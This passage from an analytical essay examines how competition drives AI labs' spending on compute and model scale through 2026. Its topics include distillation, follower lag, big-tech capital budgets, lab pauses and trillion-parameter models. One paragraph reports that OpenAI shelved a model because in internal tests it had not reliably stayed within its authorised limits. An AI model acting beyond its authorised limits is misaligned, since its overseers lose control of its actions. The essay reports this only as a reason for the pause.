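DeepSeek has since taken the second option. According to Huxiu, it had long relied on money from its founder's investment fund and economised because it had to. In June 2026 it raised about $7.4 billion from outside investors, and by September it was close to raising as much again. It was then training a model with about 2 trillion parameters, up from V3's 671 billion, and planned to follow it with one of 8 trillion. DeepSeek had evidently pursued efficiency because computing was scarce, not because it had decided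 scale was unnecessary.

### Learning from a rival's model

A follower may also be able to save a great deal of compute through distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small copy of Google's BERT that kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. A follower can do the same with a competitor's model if it can collect enough of that model's answers. Accounts of the follower's training usually leave out the compute the competitor used to train the original model, which may explain some of the steepest estimates of algorithmic progress.

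In July 2026 the US government accused Moonshot AI of distilling a competitor's model. Even if the accusation is correct, it does not show how much of a model's ability came from distillation. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher cited by Epoch AI, argues that distillation does not fully explain why Chinese models have caught up with American ones.

A follower that relies on distillation has less need to match the leader's scale, but it depends on another lab continuing to scale because, as Epoch AI points out, distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper without giving access to higher ones. The leader can also restrict the use of its models. Scher mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. If leaders did this widely and effectively, followers would have to do more of their own training, and the pressure to match the leader's compute would rise.

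### Why a follower that catches up may still be behind

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that efficiency gains help the leader too. By the time a follower can afford to match the leader's old model, the leader has used the same gains to build a better one.

A little arithmetic shows how both can be true. Suppose that the leader uses R times as much training compute as the follower, that better methods stretch each lab's compute s-fold a year, and that both labs' compute grows g-fold a year. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

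t = ln R / ln(s × g)

years. Take R = 10, and g = 5, which is the growth rate that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the most compute-intensive models. The lag is ten months if methods improve threefold a year, seven months if they improve tenfold, and six months if they improve twentyfold. These results fall within the measured range of four to ten months, although the choice of R is only a plausible guess. Faster progress shortens the lag, but the leader still has ten times the compute and remains ahead.

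A follower must increase its compute as fast as the leader does to keep its lag constant. If methods improve tenfold a year and the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, a follower whose compute stays fixed falls a further five months behind every year. Efficiency gains let a follower operate at a tenth of the leader's scale, but competition still pushes it to match the leader's growth rate unless it accepts a longer lag.

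The calculation assumes that better methods help both labs equally, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that some help large developers more. They trained small models with old and new methods and measured how much compute each improvement saved. Most saved less than half the compute, whatever the scale. The exception was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The Transformer's advantage grew from about 6-fold to 26-fold as training compute rose thirtyfold. They concluded that algorithmic progress had favoured developers with more compute.

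This is weaker evidence about today's rivals than it may seem. Leaders and followers all use Transformers now, so the study's largest effect, which came from adopting them, no longer separates the two groups. The experiments also stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated about five orders of magnitude to reach even GPT-3's scale. Newer methods may also work best in very large runs, but the experiments were too small to show whether they do.

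### When a few months' delay is costly

In the invented example of a follower choosing whether to match or wait, waiting paid off only if enough customers remained a year later. Language model prices also fall while a follower waits. Scher cites another study by Gundlach, which found that the price of a given level of performance drops five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, prices have fallen by 42 to 54% when a lab that is four months late enters the market. That lab can still make a profit if its training was cheap enough, but only the leader could sell at the earlier, higher prices.

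The length of the lag is a poor guide to commercial success. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around then. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think two open models from 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming tasks that had brought Anthropic's annual revenue to over $65 billion. Their claim about R1 is surely exaggerated, but it fits the idea that customers care whether a model is good enough for a particular job, and that once it is, they may not think a rival's newer model is worth a higher price.

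A model must be much more reliable to be good enough for long tasks. Huxiu points out that when a model works through dozens or hundreds of steps by itself, one failure can ruin the whole task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 98%, it finishes only 13% of the time. A one-point difference that a customer would hardly notice in a single answer nearly triples the number of long tasks the model finishes. A lab that sells this kind of work therefore has a strong reason not to fall even a few months behind.

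## Do labs spend more on computing because their rivals do?

At least one lab, Meta, spent more on computing because of a rival. In private messages from 2023, Meta named GPT-4 as the target for its next model. That model, Llama 3.1 405B, had less than a quarter of GPT-4's reported parameter count but used about 1.8 times as much training compute, based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Comparing parameter counts alone would therefore miss Meta's response. It is much harder to tell whether rivalry also explains the hundreds of billions of dollars that the largest technology companies now spend on data centres each year, because customers' demand for computing has grown at the same time.

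### Meta's messages about GPT-4

In October 2023, Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's work on generative AI, wrote to the researcher Hugo Touvron, "Our goal needs to be GPT-4." He added that 64,000 graphics processors were on their way and that Meta had to learn to build frontier models "and win this race." In another message he called Mistral, a French developer of open models, "peanuts for us." *Meta execs obsessed over beating OpenAI's GPT-4 internally, court filings reveal* (2025) quotes the messages, which became public in January 2025 through Kadrey v. Meta, a copyright case over the company's AI models.

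The messages give a reason for Meta's large compute budget, which its paper on Llama 3 did not explain. They also suggest that Meta's managers cared far more about OpenAI and Anthropic, which kept their models closed, than about Mistral, which gave its models away as Meta did.

The messages don't show that fear of OpenAI led Meta to buy the processors. The processors were already on their way when Al-Dahle wrote, and Meta could also use such chips to choose advertisements. The final training run for Llama 3.1 405B used at most a quarter of the number of processors he mentioned. Lawyers in a copyright case have little reason to look for a full record of how a company set its budget.

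### OpenAI's founders and Google

Fear of Google led Microsoft to invest in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI's founders had worried about Google even earlier. Evidence of their worry came out in 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, one of the founders. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that much of his testimony concerned a falling-out with OpenAI's leaders while they looked for enough money to compete with Google and other commercial pioneers. In 2017 the founders considered creating a for-profit subsidiary to raise that money. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Musk told the court that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which he thought had all the money, computers and talent.

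Musk wrote in an email that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's ability to compete with "Google/Deepmind," as Lawler (2026) reported for The Verge, while OpenAI's other leaders kept looking for money. The theory of races allows for both reactions. OpenAI had a legal interest in showing that it needed a company's money, so trial testimony may exaggerate Google's importance, and emails written years before the lawsuit are better evidence.

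Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the court a different reason for using more computing: it kept improving the results of a project to play the video game Dota 2 (Lawler and Lopatto, 2026). The first version trained on 16 processor cores. The team then doubled the number of cores every week, and by Brockman's account the program became twice as good each time. He said the team expected the gains to stop, but they never did.

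By Brockman's account, OpenAI's own test results persuaded it to use more processors. A lab with no competitors could have drawn the same conclusion from the same experiment. He also testified that DeepMind was working on something similar with a different game and "had nothing" yet, and that this contributed to a separate decision to keep OpenAI's technology private.

### What executives told investors

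On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), held in July, a Barclays analyst asked Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, whether the industry might have built too much by the following year. Pichai answered that for Alphabet the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. He said that any excess equipment would last a long time and other parts of the company could use it, while failing to invest enough to be "at the front" would do much more harm.

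This argument can be written as a simple rule. Let u be the profit a company loses for each unit of computing it lacks, and o its loss on each unit it doesn't need. If p is the chance that it will need one more unit, buying that unit pays when

p × u > (1 − p) × o

which means that p must be greater than o/(u + o). Take invented values of 4 for u and 1 for o. The company should then buy any unit that it has more than a 20% chance of needing, and it will end up with too much computing four times out of five. An industry can therefore overbuild in most years without anyone having made a foolish decision.

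Rivals can raise u, the loss from having too little capacity, because a customer who can't get service may go to a competitor and stay there. The threshold falls to 10% if u rises to 9, but also if u stays at 4 and o, the loss from having too much capacity, drops to about 0.44 because surplus equipment becomes easier to reuse. Pichai gave both kinds of reason. His remark is consistent with competitive pressure, but a company with no close rival might have said much the same about spare capacity.

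Executives also have motives for talking this way. A large budget is easier to defend to shareholders if the alternative is falling behind. A public commitment to spend may also discourage competitors, although in Dixit's model this works only if the company can't recover the money. Pichai said that Alphabet could reuse its equipment, which would weaken that threat, so he was probably trying to reassure shareholders. Alphabet has since made much firmer commitments. Its filing for the third quarter of 2026 lists $1.08 trillion of them, extending past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

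How long the equipment stays useful matters a great deal. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) gives a simplified condition for AI spending to pay for itself:

AI revenue ≥ CapEx/L + Opex + rK

CapEx is the year's spending on equipment and buildings, L is their useful life in years, Opex is the cost of running them, K is the capital invested and r is the yearly cost of that capital. Suppose a company invests $200 billion, pays $30 billion a year in running costs and has a cost of capital of 8%. It needs about $79 billion of AI revenue a year if the equipment lasts six years, and about $113 billion if it lasts three.

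*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* calls the cloud companies' spending partly defensive, because a company that doesn't invest may lose customers and partnerships with AI labs. Defensive spending can be sensible even if it only keeps customers from leaving and doesn't raise revenue. But outsiders can't see the loss that the company avoided, so they can't easily distinguish this spending from waste.

In a *Muse Wonder* interview with Cheeky Pint (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, recalled a larger gamble, his decision at the end of 2025 to spend $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone had seen the models the money would pay for. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, warned more than once that failure would be enormously expensive, according to NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work*. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, could not promise that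 the bet would succeed.

The interview appeared on 12 October 2026, the day Meta launched Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model, so Zuckerberg had a reason to present an old gamble as foresight. He said Meta builds models because its products need a particular mix of skills, such as understanding video, and because very capable AI would help him run the company. *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple's terms* (Wallace, 2026) links the spending to another wish, to stop depending on a platform that Apple controls. A company could want its own model for any of these reasons even if its competitors had stopped growing, but it would need one as good as OpenAI's only if its users could easily switch.

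### Capital spending from 2024 to 2027

Capital spending is what a company pays for long-lived assets, which for these companies are mostly data centres and the equipment in them. In July 2024 Alphabet expected to spend about $12 billion or more each quarter, which implies at least about $49 billion for the year. In the third quarter of 2025, the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft was 88% higher than a year earlier, according to an investment firm quoted in CNA's *Mixed share reaction to megacap earnings burst, Meta droops* (2025).

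The table compares each company's spending plans for 2025, as of October 2025, with its plans for 2026, as of October 2026. The 2025 figures come from Reporter.gr's *Κύμα δαπανών χωρίς προηγούμενο* (2025). For 2026, Alphabet's range comes from TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026), and Amazon's figure comes from Love and Soper's *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (2026). Meta's 2026 figure comes from its published results (Meta, 2026), and Microsoft's comes from LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The growth figures use the midpoint of each range.

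| Company | Plan for 2025 ($ billion) | Plan for 2026 ($ billion) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 91–93 | 195–205 | 117% |
| Amazon | 125 | About 220 | 76% |
| Meta | 70–72 | 135–145 | 97% |
| Microsoft | At least 94 (year to June 2026) | About 175 | Not comparable |

The four companies had planned to spend a combined total of more than $380 billion for 2025, and the total for 2026 is close to twice that. Their spending will probably rise again in 2027. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said on 28 October 2026 that capital spending would increase significantly that year, but she gave no figure. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre companies could spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24, though the estimate may cover more than these four companies.

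These figures are a loose guide to the size of training runs, because the companies rent much of their computing to customers and use another part of it to run finished models. Amazon plans to spend the most of the four, yet its chief executive, like Microsoft's, has said he is comfortable with others leading at the frontier. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, points out that this is easy for them to say, since both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. As a rough comparison, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital in the third quarter of 2026 and had a separate $7.66 billion loss that came mainly from AI research and development, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026).

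### Can demand explain the spending?

Customer demand explains much of the spending at Alphabet and Microsoft, but less of it at Meta. The next table covers the quarter that ended in September 2026, with figures for Alphabet from IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026), for Microsoft from ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, and for Meta from its own results.

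| Company | Capital spending ($ billion) | Revenue ($ billion) | Spending as a share of revenue | Growth in cloud revenue over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 127.6 | 40% | 103% |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 92.3 | 49% | 48% |
| Meta | 34.9 | 64.6 | 54% | No comparable business |

A company with a large backlog of orders would build more data centres whatever its rivals did. Alphabet's capital spending slightly more than doubled from a year earlier, and its cloud revenue doubled. Microsoft's spending grew by about 30%, more slowly than the revenue of Azure, its cloud business. Alphabet was also renting computing from other companies, which suggests that its own data centres couldn't keep up. In the spring, its subsidiary Google already had more than $460 billion of undelivered contracted work, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings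 bonanza* (2026).

But some of that demand may come from competition between labs. If OpenAI wants more computing because Anthropic has more, it signs a contract with a cloud company, whose managers can then truthfully say that they are building to meet customer demand. OpenAI had reportedly made about $1 trillion of infrastructure deals by October 2025, according to Reporter.gr. Only the labs' own plans could show how much of the demand comes from competition.

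Meta had no cloud business that needed computing, yet it spent the largest share of its revenue on it. In April 2026 Li said Meta had underestimated how much computing it would need, according to Financial Express' *Big Tech Earnings Report* (2026). By October Meta had attracted more than 10 million users to Muse, an AI assistant, but had not launched it worldwide, partly because it needs so much computing, according to The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026). This demand can explain why Meta kept spending, but Meta could only hope for it at the end of 2025, when it made the decision that Zuckerberg described, because Muse came out about nine months later, in September 2026.

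Cheaper computation is a weaker explanation for these budgets. Google's models processed more than four times as many tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, so the computing needed for each token would have had to fall by more than three quarters to keep the total constant. Prices also rose in 2026. Meta attributed part of its budget increase that April to higher component prices, and that part of the increase bought no additional computing.

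The companies could spend more than they earned because they had access to capital. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, was about -$9.1 billion, and Meta's was -$2.1 billion. Five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year, according to LaC News24. Easy borrowing would help all of them build, but it doesn't explain why they all chose to spend the money on AI.

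Shareholders worried about both overspending and falling behind, according to CNA. Alphabet's shares fell by a record amount the day after it repeated its spending plans, which cut its market value by nearly $500 billion. Microsoft had spent about $5 billion less in the quarter than analysts expected, and its share price hardly changed. Alphabet had also missed forecasts for revenue and profit, so spending may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, by late 2026 a company could not count on its share price rising if it kept up with its rivals' budgets.

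### Measuring one company's response to another

Economists don't appear to have published an estimate of how much one of these companies raises its AI spending when another does, like the one Cockburn and Henderson made for drug research. The closest study, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), compares capital spending with revenue from 2016 to 2025 and finds a shift beginning in 2023 at Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It calls this the start of an infrastructure race, but a shared response to ChatGPT's success in late 2022 would have produced the same change.

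Apple did not join in the spending. It could have bought the same chips, and its engineers could read the same scaling laws, so those two factors alone can't explain why other companies spent so much. Apple's lack of a large cloud business isn't enough to explain its restraint either, because Meta also lacks one and did join in. The two companies evidently disagreed about whether they needed a leading model of their own. Rivalry may explain the difference, but so may Zuckerberg's wish for independence from Apple.

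Two theoretical papers from 2026 deal with AI spending directly. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* compares AI spending to competition in education, where people pay for more schooling to stay ahead of one another. If a slightly better chatbot attracts far more users, each company has a reason to invest too much. The paper applies this reasoning to the companies' 2026 budgets by analogy and doesn't test it against their decisions.

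*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) contains a model with nearly the opposite result. When a rival adds AI capital, a company's own AI capital becomes less valuable, because customers compare the two companies' products. By itself, that is a reason to invest less. The proof sketch depends on the company having less than half the market. In the usual formula for this kind of market, the gain from a small improvement is proportional to

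s(1 − s)

where s is the company's market share. If a rival's improvement cuts a small company's share from 20% to 10%, this value falls from 0.16 to 0.09, and the company has less to gain from improving. If it cuts a large company's share from 70% to 60%, the value rises from 0.21 to 0.24. So a challenger can provoke the market leader, while an improvement by the leader discourages smaller firms. Four companies nearly doubled their combined spending in a year, which suggests that discouragement was not the main effect among them.

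The dates of the companies' announcements are only weak evidence. On 29 April 2026 all four published results within two minutes, and Alphabet and Meta both raised their spending plans, so neither could have been reacting to the other's announcement. Alphabet gave an acquisition as part of the reason, and Meta mentioned component prices and its earlier underestimate. The increases look more like the result of separate or shared causes than responses to each other, although each company may have guessed what the others were about to do. On 21 October Meta raised the lower end of its range by $5 billion, and the other three did not change their plans over the following eight days, but that is far too little time to redesign a budget for data centres.

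A proper estimate would need an event that changed one company's spending but was unrelated to the others' prospects, such as a local dispute that delayed a large building project. If rivals then cut back, that would be evidence of competitive pressure. Without such events, there are only 60 quarterly figures for the four companies from the start of 2023 to September 2026, a period when they were all responding to much the same news.

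### Do labs slow down when a rival does?

If rivals make a lab go faster, the lab should have more room to slow down when a rival does. Anthropic has made part of this reasoning explicit. In February 2026, it dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, according to that month's Semafor article *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. With the same safeguards, it could therefore pause or continue depending on how close its rivals were. This is competitive pressure on the pace of development, but the policy doesn't address the size of models. Anthropic may also have had other reasons for wanting more freedom, and a company can usually argue that its lead is too small.

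OpenAI paused some of its work that summer without waiting for its competitors. In August, according to Axios, it announced a two-week pause in some of the later training of its newest models. In September, the Associated Press reported a wider pause affecting its most capable models. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. These decisions followed failures in OpenAI's own systems, and they show that pressure from rivals was not strong enough to stop it from slowing down when it found problems.

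OpenAI may have given up little by stopping, because it still had a flagship model to sell. In August, Siegler listed several other possible motives for the labs' new caution. They might want rules that keep newcomers out, or want to spend less before selling shares to the public. They might have run out of computing capacity, or they might really have been frightened by what their models could do. If a lab paused because it lacked processors, the pause would not be evidence of how it weighs safety against competition.

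In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a common slowdown in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier." IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* summarises his three requests as outside evaluators with the kind of access employees have, common safety standards and international coordination on the rate of progress. Sam Altman's specific promise was that OpenAI would accept such evaluators as well, which is a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than slower training. Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay.

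Amodei's wish for coordination suggests that he thought a lab could not safely slow down alone. Critics instead called the informal agreement a cartel. Companies spending heavily to keep up with each other could all save money by agreeing to do less, whether or not their models are dangerous. Both views assume that the labs push each other to spend more than each would choose to on its own.

Such an agreement depends on how soon a lab would notice that another had broken it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical study, shows that a longer delay makes cheating more attractive, because a lab that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Suppose a lab gains $0.5 billion for each month that it secretly speeds up, and loses $2 billion once its rival finds out and the agreement collapses. Cheating is then profitable if it stays hidden for more than four months.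 If it stayed hidden for a year, as long as DeepMind took to announce Gopher, the lab would gain $6 billion before losing $2 billion. Evaluators inside each lab could shorten the delay if they were allowed to warn the other labs.

The releases of the next few weeks show little sign of restraint. The dates come from IBTimes Australia, NDTV and IBTimes UK.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
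| 28 September | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| 7 October | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5, a low-cost model |
| 7 October | OpenAI | New GPT-6 interface for ChatGPT's paying users |
| 8 October | Google | Gemini agent for office work |
| 12 October | Meta | Muse Wonder |
| Mid-October | Google | Gemini 4 Argon |
| 28 October | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, at first for selected cyber defenders only |

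Some of these were products built on existing models or cheaper versions, which a lab can release even while it slows the training of its largest models. The others had probably finished most of their training before Amodei published his essay. So we can't tell from the October releases whether Anthropic, Google or Meta changed their training plans after OpenAI paused, but we can tell that none of the three withheld finished models because of the pause.

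Google's timing looks especially competitive. It announced Carbon on the day of its financial results, and CNA describes the announcement as an attempt to counter the view that Google had fallen behind. Pichai told analysts that the company was again "leading at the frontier." On the same call, Ashkenazi told them to expect much higher capital spending in 2027. About six weeks earlier, Hassabis had endorsed a slower pace. Alphabet could spend more and still slow down if most of the new computing went to customers, but it doesn't publish how much it sets aside for training.

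## Did Anthropic's Mythos start a new round of larger models in 2026?

Mythos probably didn't start the 2026 round of larger models. Alibaba, Moonshot AI and xAI had all built or announced models with more than a trillion parameters before outsiders could have known much about Mythos, Anthropic's most capable line of models. But in August and September 2026, several Chinese companies set much higher targets of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and Mythos may have helped to raise those targets. The best account of how one of these companies chose its target points to pressure from other Chinese developers.

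### How firm are the sizes?

Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Mythos or of Fable, a related line that it offers more widely. In August 2026 Palyekar, writing for Reuters, repeated industry estimates from the Financial Times of about 8 trillion parameters for Mythos 5 and about 5 trillion for Fable 5. The Reuters article doesn't explain how anyone arrived at these estimates. Another unconfirmed figure, 10 trillion parameters for Mythos, is common online.

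We have better evidence about the models rivals have released than about those they plan. In the table, "developer" means the company or its chief gave the figure publicly, and "reported" means journalists got it from unnamed people or a private meeting.

| Made public | Developer and model | Total parameters (trillions) | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Alibaba, Qwen-3-Max-Preview | More than 1 | Developer |
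| November 2025 | xAI, Grok 5 (planned) | 6 | Developer |
| 8 April 2026 | xAI, two training runs | 6 and 10 | Developer |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek, V4-Pro | 1.6 | Developer |
| June 2026 | xAI, Grok V9-Medium | 1.5 | Developer |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | 2.8 | Developer |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | About 5 and about 8 | Outside estimates |
| August 2026 | ByteDance, unnamed model (early stage) | More than 5, perhaps 10 | Reported |
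| September 2026 | xAI, Grok 4.8 (in training) | 2.5 | Developer |
| September 2026 | Alibaba, next generation (planned) | 5 to 10 | Developer |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek, next two models | 2, then 8 | Reported |

The first Alibaba entry comes from Chang's *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (2026). Huxiu gives the sizes of V4-Pro and K3 and describes Alibaba's and DeepSeek's later plans.

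Elon Musk's figures for xAI, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026, are hard to reconcile. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* (2025), he told an investment conference that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4, which puts Grok 4 at 3 trillion. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) describes Grok V9-Medium, with 1.5 trillion, as about three times the size of the model xAI was then offering, which puts that model at about 500 billion. Either xAI shrank its models sharply after Grok 4, as other labs did after GPT-4, or Musk was counting different things. If xAI did shrink them, Grok 4.8 is still smaller than Grok 4 was.

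Announced plans also fall behind schedule. Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight* (2026) notes that Musk promised in June to release a new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year, but did not do so. In November, a year after he gave Grok 5's size, he expected it to overtake one of Anthropic's models in another "2 or 3 months," according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

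### Which plans came before Mythos?

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated a preview of Mythos in March 2026. Other labs may have heard rumours of the model before then, as they may have with GPT-3, but a plan they made in the autumn of 2025 is very unlikely to be a response to Mythos.

A finished model can be a response to Mythos only if it came out late enough to allow for training. Palyekar estimates that pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from general data, takes three to six months. DeepSeek launched V4-Pro in late April, so it must have settled on the model's size by about January. Moonshot released K3 in July, so even with the shortest pre-training and only a few weeks of fine-tuning, it would have had to start by about March. That is probably too early for K3 to be a response to Mythos, though it could just about have been one if the project moved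 very fast.

Musk came closest to saying that a lab was building large models because it was behind. On 8 April he listed training runs at xAI, including the two in the table, and said, "Some catching up to do." But he had already given Grok 5's size as 6 trillion five months earlier, and in August 2025 he had said that its training would begin the next month. The 10-trillion run could be a later addition. If so, xAI must have planned it within weeks of hearing about Mythos. Musk may also have meant that xAI had to catch up with its rivals in general.

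The plans of ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek came late enough to be responses to Mythos, but a target set in August or September could equally be a reaction to K3, to new money or to a trend that had begun a year earlier. Chang cites a report by the Chinese broker Donghai Securities that the country's developers were moving quickly from models with billions of parameters to models with trillions, and attributes the push partly to lower costs and investors' enthusiasm.

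OpenAI and Google keep their models' sizes secret, so outsiders can't apply the timing test to them. This is a serious gap, because they compete with Anthropic more directly than anyone in the table does. Huxiu mentions online rumors that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has around 10 trillion parameters, but offers no evidence.

### ByteDance's gamble

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is the only developer in the table whose reasoning is available in any detail. *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，张一鸣：不蒸馏、别被Coding这种短期热点影响* (陈 and 高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet LatePost, reported on 6 August that the company was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters. ByteDance's AI division, Seed, had released a language model in February to a muted reception. Around the same time Zhipu, a much smaller Chinese company, released GLM-5, which many saw as the first Chinese model to rival Anthropic's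 Opus. K3 followed, and several outside evaluators placed it close to the best closed models from abroad.

Many of Seed's teams spent the first half of the year reconsidering their approach. According to 陈 and 高, one reason for the new plan was a belief that ByteDance should stop trying to catch up at existing sizes and go straight to models several times larger than its peers', in the hope of taking the lead. A person close to Seed called this "like a gamble." The plan resembles the patent-race model of Fudenberg and colleagues, in which a firm that is one step behind may pay more than twice the usual cost to take two steps at once.

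ByteDance also had a commercial motive for the plan. Its cloud business, Volcano Engine, has about half of the Chinese market for access to models, and aimed to raise its revenue from about 15 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 40 billion. But use of ByteDance's models reached only 180 trillion tokens in June, compared with a planned 250 to 300 trillion. Models that generate images and video accounted for more than half of the actual use. Programmers were choosing other companies' language models, and annual revenue had passed $1 billion at Zhipu and $300 million at Moonshot.

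This is competitive pressure in the full sense, but it came mostly from Chinese companies. 陈 and 高 compare the planned model with K3 and with Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, but never mention Mythos. The Financial Times made that comparison a day later, when it reported that the planned model might have as many as 10 trillion parameters. Anthropic still mattered to ByteDance in other ways. 智东西's *曝字节训10亿参数大模型，或超Mythos 5，张一鸣、梁汝波先后发声* (2026) reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff he wanted Seed's models to join the world's best, and that its chief executive cited Anthropic's programming tool as an example when he admitted that ByteDance's own models were not outstanding at programming.

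ByteDance also had evidence from its own work that larger models performed better. In 2025 most developers of video models thought that larger-scale pre-training would bring little further improvement. A rival, Kuaishou, had tried a larger model and abandoned the attempt. ByteDance spent nearly a year on Seedance 2.0, a video model with 200 billion parameters, and LatePost reports that it was soon widely regarded as the best in the world. An employee concluded that users go to whichever product is most capable. A company could learn this from its own success without any rival building a larger model. Seedance may be a poor guide to language models, though, because its core algorithm team had only a dozen or so people, and a language model of several trillion parameters needs far more data and engineering.

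It is unclear how far the project had got by August. LatePost described the model as under discussion, while the Financial Times described it as already in pre-training. 智东西 adds that ByteDance would fix the final size only at a later stage. Engineers normally have to settle a model's size before the main training run, so the team may still have been running preliminary experiments. That would also explain why one outlet heard about a plan and the other about training. ByteDance was at least serious enough to reorganise its Seed team, which it had reportedly finished doing by 20 August, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026).

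A model with 5 trillion parameters would be only 1.8 times the size of K3. ByteDance would need nearly 10 trillion to reach "several times" the size of its peers' models, and more if their models grew. On 22 September, less than seven weeks after LatePost's article, Alibaba's chief executive said the company's next generation of models would have 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Given the timing, Alibaba could have been responding to ByteDance as easily as to Anthropic.

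ByteDance may lack training data more than model size. In November Zhang told his AI staff that Seed's training data were orders of magnitude smaller than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that ByteDance would not catch up until 2029 or 2030, according to City News Service's *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant*. The company would spend up to $70 billion over three years to close the gap. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】傳張一鳴揚言字節AI最快2029年追平OpenAI與Anthropic* (2026) describes the data only as smaller. Either way, a larger model does not reduce the penalty for limited data in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues.

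There may be a way for a lab with little text to benefit from more parameters. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, study models that read the same text many times. Leaving out a term for combining several models, their formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ (N/U^γ)^κ

U is the amount of distinct text and R is the number of times the model is trained on it. The last term is a penalty for overfitting, where a model memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. The penalty is zero for a single pass through the text and grows with repetition and model size. Vegesna and colleagues found that, with suitable training settings, the best model size keeps rising with compute even if the amount of text stays fixed. For 5 trillion tokens of text, the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives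 250 billion parameters. At 10^29 FLOP, their law gives nearly 7,000 times as many, counted across all the combined models.

That compute budget is about 2,600 times what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and the result extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The work also appeared in November, so it can't have been the reason for targets that ByteDance and Alibaba had set months earlier.

### Growth in total and active parameters

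The new totals exaggerate how much computation the models do, because the largest recent models with published designs are mixtures of experts.

| Model | Released | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 | 175 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% |
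| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | 3.7% |

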